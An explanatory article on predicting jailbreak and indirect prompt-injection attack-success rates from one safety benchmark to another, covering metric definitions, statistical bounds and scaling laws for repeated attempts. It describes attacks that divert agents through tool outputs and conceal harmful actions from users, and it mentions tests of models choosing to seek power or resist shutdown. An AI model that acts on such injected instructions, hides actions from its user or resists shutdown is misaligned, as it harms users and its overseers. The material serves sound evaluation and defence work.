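# Predicting Attack-Success Rates from One AI Safety Benchmark to Another

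## What does an attack-success rate measure, and what is forecast from it?

An attack-success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked scenarios, in which the attacker reaches the goal. Developers of large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, often publish these rates in a safety document called a system card when they release a model. Readers then use the rates to forecast how the model will do on other benchmarks that nobody has run on it yet. How useful that forecast is depends first on what the rate counts.

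The rates come mainly from two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes an input meant to make a model comply with a harmful request that it would normally refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party places instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page, an email or the output of a software tool, to divert the model from its user's task. Researchers often call this *indirect* prompt injection, to distinguish it from text that a user types to override the developer's instructions. Indirect injection matters most for agents, which are models that can act by calling tools.

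A suite is a fixed set of tasks and attacks with a scoring rule, and one benchmark may contain several suites. A forecast uses the known result on one suite (the source suite) to predict the result on another (the target suite).

### What the fraction counts

Suppose a tester attacks an invented model in five scenarios, four times each. A 1 marks a success.

| Scenario | Try 1 | Try 2 | Try 3 | Try 4 |
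|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Five of the twenty attempts succeed, so the ASR per attempt is 25%. At least one attempt succeeds in three of the five scenarios, so the ASR per scenario is 60%. The ASR per scenario depends on the attempt budget, *k*, the number of attempts allowed before a scenario counts as withstood. With k = 1, an attack succeeds only in scenario D, so the rate is 20%; with k = 2, one also succeeds in scenario B, so the rate is 40%. The ASR per attempt depends on the stopping rule. If the tester stops attacking each scenario after its first success, only three of 15 attempts succeed, and the ASR per attempt drops from 25% to 20%.

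All of these are legitimate attack-success rates. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the common per-scenario version as

$$\widehat{ASR}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, t \le K_i : J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\right]$$

where $q_i$ is one of $n$ goals, $y_{it}$ is the model's response on try $t$, and $J$ equals 1 when the response counts as a success. $K_i$ is the number of tries actually made on goal $i$, up to a maximum of $K$. A goal therefore adds one to the total whether the attacker reached it once or forty times. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) turns the measure round and reports the share of scenarios that resist the first k attempts, so there a high number is good news. For the invented model above, that share at k = 4 is 40%.

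The choice of denominator can greatly change an attack-success rate. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public prompt-injection competition held by Gray Swan, an AI security firm. After duplicates were removed, 464 participants had made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging, and succeeded 8,648 times. That is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues divide by attempts, so comparing their rates with those from a contest that divides by submissions would introduce an error of about a factor of four.

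The $J$ in the formula is the judge, which is the rule, program or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. The judge can affect the success rate more than the attack does. Nguyen and colleagues tested one family of jailbreaks on 150 pairs of request and model. A judge that counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success found 144 successes (96.0%), while a language model that graded how specific and convincing the answers were found 4 (2.7%). They read the final responses from one of the three models, and 31 of 50 only translated the request and did not answer it. The first judge counted these translations as successes because they contained no refusal.

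Finally, an attack-success rate depends on the threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to know, control and want, and how many tries are allowed. In the Gray Swan competition, the attacker controls a fixed part of one outside document, sees the conversation so far and knows exactly which harmful action to aim for, but does not see the full definitions of the agent's tools. Real attackers usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. That is fair for the attacker's knowledge but less clear for effort, since a longer contest with a larger prize might have produced attacks that nobody found in three weeks.

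*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) centres its account on the threat model, which has three parts: a criterion of success, a distribution of harmful goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works. Together these determine a probability of success, which the published ASR estimates. Two suites with different threat models estimate different probabilities, and running the first suite for longer gives a more precise estimate of the first probability. Forecasting the second probability from that estimate requires a further assumption about how the two are related.

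### The suites that recur

Six benchmarks come up repeatedly in work on this question, three for harmful requests and three for prompt injection.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 with images, which an attack method tries to draw out of a model. A classifier determines whether each output shows the behaviour, except in copyright cases, where a separate program checks for the protected text. The attack-success rate (ASR) is the percentage of test cases that produce the behaviour.

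*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduces StrongREJECT, a benchmark with 313 forbidden prompts and a language model that grades each answer from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and any other answer scores the average of how specific and how convincing it is. The mean grade is therefore not the share of attacks that succeed. A mean of 0.3 can come from ten answers of which three score 1 and the rest score 0, or from ten answers that each score 0.3.

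*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests how agents, rather than chatbots, respond to harmful user requests. It has 110 malicious tasks, or 440 with variants, and gives the agent imitation tools to carry them out. Checks, most of them hand-written, award partial credit for the steps completed, and a second judge counts refusals. An agent that agrees to every task but does them badly gets a low harm score, so the refusal rate is needed to tell whether a low score reflects restraint or incompetence.

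*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tests attacks that arrive through a tool's output. It pairs 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. An attack succeeds if the agent uses the harmful tool or, when the aim is data theft, if it both fetches the private data and sends it off. The main results exclude runs with invalid output.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent on whole jobs, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel, in four simulated settings. It has 97 user tasks and 629 attacked cases. Code then checks the state of the simulated setting to see whether the attacker's goal was achieved, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a language model acting as judge.

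The name "Gray Swan benchmark" refers to two suites. The older one, the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, grew out of a public challenge described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). The newer one covers only indirect prompt injection. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that it contains 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks on coding, tool use and graphical interfaces, and that Anthropic switched to it because its Claude models had nearly saturated the older one. In Gray Swan's competition on the same kind of attack, a program checks whether the agent took the harmful action. In most scenarios, a language model also checks that the agent's final message hides the action from the user, so an attack fails if the message reveals it.

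### A score belongs to a system

Testers measure the ASR of a system, which is a model with particular settings, instructions, tools and safeguards, even though people speak of it as the model's ASR. VentureBeat reported widely different results for Claude Opus 4.6 in different systems. In a restricted coding environment, the model withstood all 200 attempts. When it operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A table with only one ASR for Claude Opus 4.6 could be reporting any of these results.

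Older results vary in the same way. On InjecAgent, Zhan and colleagues measured an ASR of 23.6% for GPT-4 with a general prompt for using tools, and 6.6% for the version that OpenAI had trained to call them. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and adding a separate attack detector lowered the rate to 8%. Testers also deliberately remove components. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* tested the Gemini models without safety classifiers or outside defences, which is sensible for studying the model itself but doesn't show how the product would score. Dziemian and colleagues turned thinking off for most of their 13 models to make the comparison fair to models without that feature.

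Not every component of a system affects the attack-success rate in every case. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, varied the instructions given to two current models and concluded that their resistance to his browser attacks came from the trained weights. Without such a comparison, forecasters can't assume that a component is irrelevant. They have to specify the system tested on each benchmark and treat a change of safeguards between source and target as a change in what is being forecast.

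### Three things to forecast

Someone who asks whether a low attack-success rate will stay low on another benchmark may want a forecast of at least three things: the rate on the target benchmark, the ranking of several models on it, or the probability that the rate stays below some threshold. That threshold might be the highest rate a company will accept before it gives an agent access to email.

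Two invented models, Alder and Birch, score 1% and 3% on the source suite. A forecaster predicts that Alder will also have the lower rate on the target suite, at 2% to Birch's 6%, and thinks it very likely that both will stay below 10%. Here are two possible results.

| | Alder | Birch | Level | Order | Both below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 2% | 6% | | Alder lower | very likely |
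| First outcome | 15% | 40% | far off | right | no |
| Second outcome | 5% | 4% | within 3 points | wrong | yes |

After the first outcome a buyer who only wanted the safer of the two has chosen well, and a security team that relied on the 10% limit is in trouble. After the second, the team is fine and the buyer has picked the slightly worse model. (Strictly, one bad result cannot refute "very likely". That takes a run of such forecasts.)

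The first pattern appears in published figures when the attempt budget changes. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results on the newer Gray Swan suite. The attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. For its predecessor, Opus 4.8, the rates were 0.5% and 5.5%. Opus 5 remained the more resistant model, but both rates rose about tenfold, so both models would meet a 1% limit at one attempt and exceed it within 15.

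### Harder, different, or just a new sample

A target suite can be related to the source suite in several ways. In the closest relation, the target is a new random sample of tasks from the same pool, with the same attacks and judge, so the two results differ only by sampling error. AgentHarm comes close to offering this, since Andriushchenko and colleagues keep 132 of the 440 tasks private, partly to detect contamination. Contamination means that the public tasks were in a model's training data, and a gap between the public and private results that is too large for chance would suggest it.

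A harder suite uses the same kind of attack but makes it stronger or allows more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Claude Opus 4.5's ASR on a Gray Swan benchmark as 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at a hundred. A suite also becomes harder when it replaces static attacks, which are fixed beforehand, with adaptive ones, which the attacker revises in response to the system under test.

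In InjecAgent, Zhan and colleagues ran the same 1,054 cases twice, the second time with a standard line of text added to reinforce each attacker's instruction. The attack-success rate rose for 19 of the 20 agents in their main results, and for GPT-4 with the general prompt it doubled to 47.0%. The exception was Claude-2, which fell from 11.4% to 3.4%. OpenOrca-Mistral, a smaller open model, rose from 3.4% to 10.5%, so the two swapped order. Someone forecasting from the first run could have correctly predicted that both would stay under 12% and still got their order wrong. The second run was harder for the average agent, but not for every agent. The added line may have made the attack easier for Claude-2 to recognise, but the rates alone aren't enough to tell.

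A different suite changes the tasks, the channel through which the attack arrives, or the harm at stake. AgentHarm, for example, tests whether an agent will refuse a malicious user, and AgentDojo tests whether it will ignore a malicious third party while serving an honest user, so neither is a harder version of the other. The starkest contrast comes from Saban. None of 140 multi-step attacks on browser tasks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but hand-written attacks on a related suite for coding agents succeeded against the same weights up to 100% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, since 100% is the worst result on one suite and zero is the pooled result on the other. Even so, no adjustment for stronger attacks would have predicted the second figure from the first.

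A forecaster knows which way the attack-success rate will probably move if the second benchmark is simply harder than the first, but even the direction is uncertain if the two differ in other ways. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, sorted 40 benchmarks along six axes: where the adversarial pressure comes from, how realistic the environment is, what the agent can do, how scoring works, how fine-grained the scoring is, and whether the safety score accounts for usefulness. They ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks and found no evidence that the rankings agreed.

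Real pairs of suites often fall into more than one category. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios, and in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan suite. The Gray Swan suite covers different tasks and uses different attacks, so the difference of two percentage points has no single cause. A forecaster predicting the second result from the first would have needed to estimate the effects of the new tasks and the new attacks separately.

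## What does a low rate establish about the suite it came from?

A low attack-success rate can support a forecast about another suite only if it describes its own suite well. If two of 100 attempts succeed, the measured rate is 2%, but a rerun of the same test could easily produce no successes or five. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true probability in 95% of repeated experiments.

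### Intervals for rates near zero

The simplest interval takes the measured rate $\hat{p}$ from $n$ attempts and extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, where the standard error is $\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$. It works badly when $\hat{p}$ is near zero. For two successes in 100 attempts, it runs from −0.7% to 4.7%. For no successes, it has zero width, which wrongly implies that 100 failures are enough to prove the attack never works.

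The Wilson interval fixes this by computing the standard error from each candidate value of the true probability $p$, and not from the measured rate. It keeps every $p$ for which

$$|\hat{p}-p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

and solving for $p$ gives the two ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

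For two successes in 100, the interval runs from 0.55% to 7.0%. With no successes, the lower end is zero and the upper end simplifies to $z^2/(n+z^2)$, which is 3.7% for 100 attempts.

For a run with no successes there is also a shortcut, the rule of three. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, all $n$ fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that probability drops to 5%. Taking logarithms of $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives $n\ln(1-p) \approx -3$, and since $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, $p \approx 3/n$. A hundred failures therefore leave an upper bound of about 3%. (Wilson's 3.7% is higher mainly because it is the top of a two-sided interval, which allows for only a 2.5% chance of error at that end.)

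The bound shrinks quickly with more attempts. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) discusses a test in which all 6,000 attempts at prompt injection failed, which gives a bound of 3/6,000, or 0.05%. Willison still advises against deploying a system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through. His advice is consistent with this bound, which applies only to further attempts of the kind that failed.

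Even for attempts of the same kind, a model with no recorded failures may still fail. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri took HarmBench prompts on which Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, had not complied once in 100 runs, and ran each of them 100,000 times. The model complied at least once on some of those prompts and never on others, a difference that the 100 runs had not revealed.

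### Counting attempts or counting scenarios

Suppose a tester runs 100 scenarios ten times each and no attack succeeds. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the attack-success rate of 0.3% (3/1,000) if the tester counts runs and 3% (3/100) if the tester counts scenarios. Which bound applies depends on what the rate is meant to describe.

0.3% is a correct upper bound on the average attack-success rate over those particular 100 scenarios, provided that repeated runs of a scenario are independent. The bound holds even if some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, because for a given average rate, uneven difficulty makes it less likely that a test will record no successful attacks.

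But a forecaster usually cares about the larger pool of emails, web pages and jobs that those 100 scenarios represent, and running one scenario ten times reveals little about the scenarios the tester left out. If the attack always works in 2% of the pool's scenarios and never works in the rest, the true rate is 2%, almost seven times the 0.3% bound. A random sample of 100 scenarios would miss every vulnerable one 13% of the time ($0.98^{100}$), and running each scenario more times would not change that. For a new scenario from the same pool, the appropriate bound is 3%.

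Most suites fall between these extremes. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two runs of the same scenario, then $n$ scenarios with $m$ runs each carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent runs. With $\rho = 0.2$, the thousand runs above are worth about 357, and the bound is 0.84%. Unfortunately, when every run fails the data contain no information about $\rho$, so the tester has to borrow an estimate from a related test in which some attacks succeeded.

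Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 happens to contain such a pair. Professional red-teamers, people whose job is to attack systems in order to find their weaknesses, made ten attempts in each of the 129 browser scenarios. With the strongest safeguards on, none succeeded. Counting attempts gives an upper bound of 0.23%, and counting scenarios gives 2.3%. With the safeguards off, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, which is about 48 of 1,290, and all of them fell in just 11 scenarios. Had every scenario been equally vulnerable, about 40 would have fallen at least once. The successes were heavily clustered, so 2.3% is the safer bound for a new browser scenario. (The safeguards may have changed the clustering as well as the rate, and Anthropic curated the scenarios, so treating them as a random sample is generous.)

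The same card has an even more extreme case. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where Opus 5 operated a graphical interface, and 0.54% of the 2,800 attempts succeeded. All of these successes, about 15, came from a single scenario. Treating the attempts as the sample gives a narrow Wilson interval for the success rate, from 0.33% to 0.88%. But estimating the chance that the attacker would succeed within 200 attempts in a new scenario requires treating the scenarios as the sample, and one success in 14 gives an interval from 1.3% to 31%.

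The choice of unit can even reverse a comparison. In the browser test without safeguards, attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in a slightly smaller share of attempts with extended thinking on than with it off (0.93% versus 1.01%), but they succeeded at least once in more scenarios (nine versus seven). These differences are too small to show whether thinking helps or hurts. Anthropic likewise calls a rise from 0.39% to 0.43% in the graphical-interface test indistinguishable from noise, since it came from one additional success.

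Attempts can also cluster by attacker. Dziemian and colleagues report that a small number of skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results of the Gray Swan competition, and that participants could adapt a strategy that had worked on one model to another. The competition's 271,588 attempts therefore amount to far fewer independent trials, and an interval that treats each attempt as independent would be much too narrow.

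### From one attempt to many

Attackers can usually try again, so a forecaster often needs to convert a rate at one attempt into a rate at $k$ attempts. If every attempt succeeds with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, each fails with probability $1-p$ and all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is

$$\text{ASR}@k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

For small $p$ and $k$ this is close to $kp$, so ten attempts give nearly ten times the rate.

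Here are the rates this formula predicts from one attempt, next to the rates testers measured. The Decoder reported the Claude Opus 4.5 figures from a Gray Swan benchmark, and the rest come from Anthropic's results on the newer Gray Swan suite.

| Model | ASR at one attempt | Attempts (k) | Predicted ASR | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
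| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The prediction is too high every time, and rounding does not explain the error. Even if the true rate for Opus 5 at one attempt were 0.15%, the lowest value that rounds to 0.2%, the formula would still predict 2.2%.

The formula overshoots because it assumes all scenarios are equally difficult. Three hypothetical suites of 100 scenarios, each with an average rate of 1% at one attempt, show how much this assumption matters.

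| Suite | k = 1 | k = 15 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario at 1% | 1% | 14% | 63% |
| Ten scenarios at 10%, the rest at 0% | 1% | 7.9% | 10% |
| One scenario at 100%, the rest at 0% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In the bottom row, the attacker succeeds at once in the one vulnerable scenario, and further attempts fail in the other 99. The middle row shows a milder version of this effect. Because $(1-p)^k$ is a convex function of $p$, its average over unequal scenarios is at least as large as its value at the average $p$. At least as many scenarios therefore withstand all $k$ attempts as the formula predicts. For independent attempts, the equal-difficulty formula gives an upper bound on the success rate after $k$ attempts, and a forecaster who has only the rate at one attempt can use it as a cautious estimate.

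The published figures for Opus 5 are consistent with a suite whose scenarios vary widely in difficulty. If 27 of the 28 scenarios in the newer Gray Swan suite were immune and each attempt on the last one succeeded 5.6% of the time, the overall rate would be 0.2% at one attempt and 2.1% at 15, close to what Anthropic reported. Many other mixes of difficulty would also fit, but they give different rates when more attempts are allowed. At 100 attempts, this mix gives 3.6%, while the formula that assumes equal difficulty gives 18%. The rates at one and 15 attempts aren't enough to tell which is closer to the truth.

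What a low rate means also depends on what counts as an attempt. Anthropic describes the rate at $k$ as the probability that an attacker finds a successful attack after $k$ attempts. The attacks come from a fixed pool of 1,130 that had worked against several models in a competition. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes a similar pool for the older Gray Swan benchmark. The attacks on these suites are therefore static, and the formula would not cover an adaptive attacker, whose attempts are not independent.

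Anthropic does not specify whether the 15 attempts use 15 different attacks or may repeat some. If only one of a scenario's roughly 40 attacks works, 15 different attacks would include it 37.5% of the time, and 15 random draws with repeats would include it 32% of the time. Avoiding repeats raises the rate at 15 attempts, so it cannot explain why the measured rates are lower than the formula's. But if the attacker runs one attack 15 times, the successes cluster by attack as well as by scenario, and the rate grows even more slowly.

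### Forecasting failures that have not yet appeared

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of a rare failure but doesn't estimate the rate itself. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to estimate it, using a few hundred queries that seem harmless to predict what will happen when users send tens of thousands.

Their method first replaces the yes-or-no result of each query with its elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled response to the query shows the unwanted behaviour. Suppose a model complies with a query once in 1,000 runs. A single run would almost certainly record a failed attack, but the elicitation probability is 0.1%, which distinguishes the query from one on which the model complies once in a million runs. The forecaster can measure this probability even when no attack has succeeded in ordinary testing.

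Most of the danger lies in the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues therefore ask how high the worst one in $n$ will be as $n$ grows. They turn each probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

which rises with $p$ and stretches out the values near zero. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as the highest flood in a century, implies that under fairly general conditions the largest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the type called Gumbel. In its upper tail, the share of queries that score above $\psi$, written $S(\psi)$, follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

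$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

where $a$ is negative. They fit this line by least squares to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. The worst query in $n$ is the one that a share $1/n$ of queries match or exceed, so setting $S = 1/n$ and solving gives its score, $\psi_n = -(\log n + b)/a$. Reversing the transformation turns the score back into a probability, $p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$.

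The straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks $-\log p$ by the same factor. As a hypothetical example, an evaluation uses 1,000 queries.

| Queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-4}$ = 0.01% | measured |
| 1,000 | $10^{-3}$ = 0.1% | measured |
| 10,000 | $10^{-2.25}$ = 0.56% | forecast |
| 100,000 | $10^{-1.69}$ = 2.1% | forecast |

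The size of the exponent falls by a quarter at each step, from 4 to 3 to 2.25 to 1.69. A developer who had seen nothing worse than one failure in 1,000 responses would expect a deployment of 100,000 queries to include one that elicits the behaviour about once in 50 responses. (Jones and colleagues fit ten points rather than two, but the extrapolation works the same way.)

From the forecast tail they calculate three quantities: the elicitation probability of the worst query, the share of queries above some threshold, and the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one bad response if the model answers each of the $n$ queries once:

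$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

The total risk can be high even when each query is unlikely to succeed. If each of 10,000 independent queries has a 0.01% chance of eliciting a harmful response, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

#### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, a language model generated 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could compute directly from a model's internal probabilities. They compared their method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores.

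For the worst query, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for the baseline. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If both figures weight the forecasts in the same way, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average error fell from a factor of about 100 with evaluation sets of 100 queries to about 20 with sets of 1,000. The probability of one exact sentence is often tiny, so an error of a large factor can be small in absolute terms, and the average absolute errors were all below 0.02.

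The method did better at predicting how many queries would exceed a threshold that few or none had reached in the evaluation. Its average error there was 0.8 orders of magnitude, a factor of about six, compared with 3.7 for the baseline. Its error for aggregate risk was in between, at 1.3 orders of magnitude compared with the baseline's 2.5.

In a smaller experiment that came closer to real attacks, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 full responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku, for 10,000 queries on each topic they tested, and checked whether each response contained a key piece of harmful information. The forecast for the worst query was now off by a factor of only 1.5 on average. They give the absolute error as 0.172 in one place and 0.12 in another, both much lower than the 0.29 error from assuming that no later query will be worse than the worst so far. When the worst query went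 from below 50% in evaluation to above 50% in deployment, the forecasts predicted the crossing 75% of the time.

They also tested the method on behaviour without an attacker. They used multiple-choice questions on which a model might choose to seek power or resist shutdown, with a large set of system prompts. For single questions, the method again beat the baseline, with an average error of 0.05 against 0.12. When they averaged over sets of ten questions, the two performed about equally well.

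The errors leaned in the safer direction. In the main test, the method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. But a line through ten points depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the evaluation set, and Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty ranges for their forecasts to future work. They also forecast only up to three orders of magnitude beyond the size of the evaluation set, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would require running a billion queries.

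Pernice and Aranguri are concerned instead that the straight line may reflect how harmfulness varies among the prompts in a dataset more than how a model's responses vary in a given situation. If so, a new set of prompts could have a different line even for the same model. To estimate the failure rate for a single prompt, they blend the model with a version that rarely refuses, measure the rate in these blends, where failures are common, and extrapolate back to the original model. On Qwen 3 4B, this method was as good as plain repeated sampling at distinguishing prompts that eventually failed from prompts that never did, and it needed up to 30 times fewer runs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also treats the two approaches as complementary, since a better estimate for each query could be used in Jones and colleagues' forecast.

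### Power laws in repeated attempts

Jones and colleagues increase the number of queries. A forecaster can also hold the queries fixed and increase the number of attempts at each one, which is what $k$ measures in the Gray Swan results. Here researchers had found a curious regularity. In both mathematics problems and jailbreaks, the average success rate followed

$$-\log(\text{ASR}@k) \approx a k^{-b}$$

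which is a power law, a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Yet the formula for a single scenario, $1-(1-p)^k$, implies that the chance of withstanding $k$ attempts falls exponentially, which is much faster.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how both can be true. Consider a suite whose scenarios have single-attempt probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. A scenario with $p = 0.5$ withstands nine attempts 0.2% of the time and essentially never withstands 99. The average over the whole suite is

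$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

so 10% of scenarios withstand nine attempts, 1% withstand 99 and 0.1% withstand 999. Each tenfold increase in attempts removes nine-tenths of the survivors, which is a power law with $b = 1$. Easy scenarios drop out almost immediately, and at each larger budget the survivors are mostly scenarios whose $p$ is below about $1/k$. The power law describes how many such scenarios there are.

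The general result replaces the even spread with a density that behaves like $Cp^{b-1}$ near zero. For large $k$, $(1-p)^k$ is close to $e^{-kp}$, and the average chance of surviving becomes

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-kp}\,Cp^{b-1}\,dp = C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, a constant for a given $b$. When few scenarios survive, this share is nearly equal to $-\log(\text{ASR}@k)$. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse: under mild conditions, a power law in $k$ can arise only if the single-attempt probabilities have this shape near zero.

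Schaeffer and colleagues checked the account against existing data, with up to 10,000 attempts per item. One set covered seven small Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems, and the other covered jailbreaks of seven models, including versions of Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, on 159 HarmBench prompts. Success on each item followed the exponential, and the single-attempt rates were distributed near zero roughly as the account requires. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose average success rate rose faster than any power law. They attribute this to every prompt succeeding within the attempt limit, which left no very hard prompts to slow the rise in the average.

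A tester can therefore forecast the success rate at any $k$ by estimating the distribution of single-attempt probabilities and computing the rate from it, instead of fitting a line to the success rates at several budgets. Prompts with no successes stay in the calculation as values somewhere between 0 and $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of samples. When Schaeffer and colleagues tested this method on synthetic data with a known exponent, it estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the fitted line's relative error.

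#### The case against a fixed exponent

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, September 2026) disputes that repeated jailbreaking follows a power law. Biroli accepts that the curve comes from averaging over unequal prompts, but proposes that single-attempt success probabilities are approximately log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve). A log-normal distribution has fewer extremely hard prompts than a power law requires. As the number of attempts grows, hard prompts become scarcer and the exponent slowly rises.

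The drift can be large. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the models in the study, putting the fitted values into Biroli's formula gives an exponent of about 0.5 near 100 attempts and about 1.5 near 10,000. A forecaster who measured the exponent at 100 attempts and assumed it stayed constant would overestimate how many prompts still had no successful attack after 10,000, and so underestimate the attack-success rate.

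Biroli tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on up to 400 prompts from AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests. In most runs, Biroli applied random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, at a strength chosen to give single-attempt success rates of a few percent. Biroli reports that a statistical model with five parameters, fitted on at most 100 noisy variants per prompt, predicted the success rate at 10,000. The paper also reports that this held for prompts left out of the fit and under two judges.

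The five parameters also separate the number of variants of a prompt from the number of times the attacker runs each variant, whereas a single $k$ combines them. Biroli finds that success grows with a different exponent in each. This matters for the Gray Swan figures, where fifteen runs of one attack and one run each of fifteen attacks would both count as $k = 15$.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The theorem of Schaeffer and colleagues applies only if the hardest prompts are as numerous as a power law requires, and Biroli argues that they are not. Data are scarcest on those prompts. A prompt that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts will probably not succeed in 10,000, and a suite of 159 prompts may contain only a few like it. A small suite also produces a misleading trend at large numbers of attempts, because once only the hardest prompt is left, the average follows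 that prompt's own exponential. Biroli uses this effect to explain reports that the power law eventually gives way to exponential growth, and it might also explain the Llama 3 8B results.

The evidence does not show whether a straight line or a slowly bending curve is right for the models now in use. Schaeffer and colleagues tested commercial models, but from the 2024 generation, and Biroli tested small open models with an unusual kind of perturbation. Over a tenfold increase in attempts the choice hardly matters, because a slowly bending curve looks straight over a short distance. Over a hundredfold increase it can change the forecast by a factor of several, so it is sensible to compute both forecasts and report the range.

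Both laws are also hard to apply to a model with a very low rate. They describe what happens after attacks have succeeded in most scenarios, and Opus 5, at 2.0% within 15 attempts, is far from that stage. Both laws assume that every scenario has some chance of eventually being attacked successfully. If some scenarios are immune to the attacks in the pool, the success rate will level off below 100%, which neither law allows for.

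### More attempts on the same suite

All of these calculations assume that new queries come from the same distribution as the old ones. Jones and colleagues set the evaluation and deployment distributions equal. They note that real attackers may adapt their queries and that users may find new uses for models, but they did not test either possibility. Schaeffer and colleagues average over one fixed set of problems. Biroli's model covers only noise that is independent from one variant to the next, which excludes any attack that improves step by step. These methods can extrapolate from 15 attempts to 1,500, but they have no term for a change of suite.

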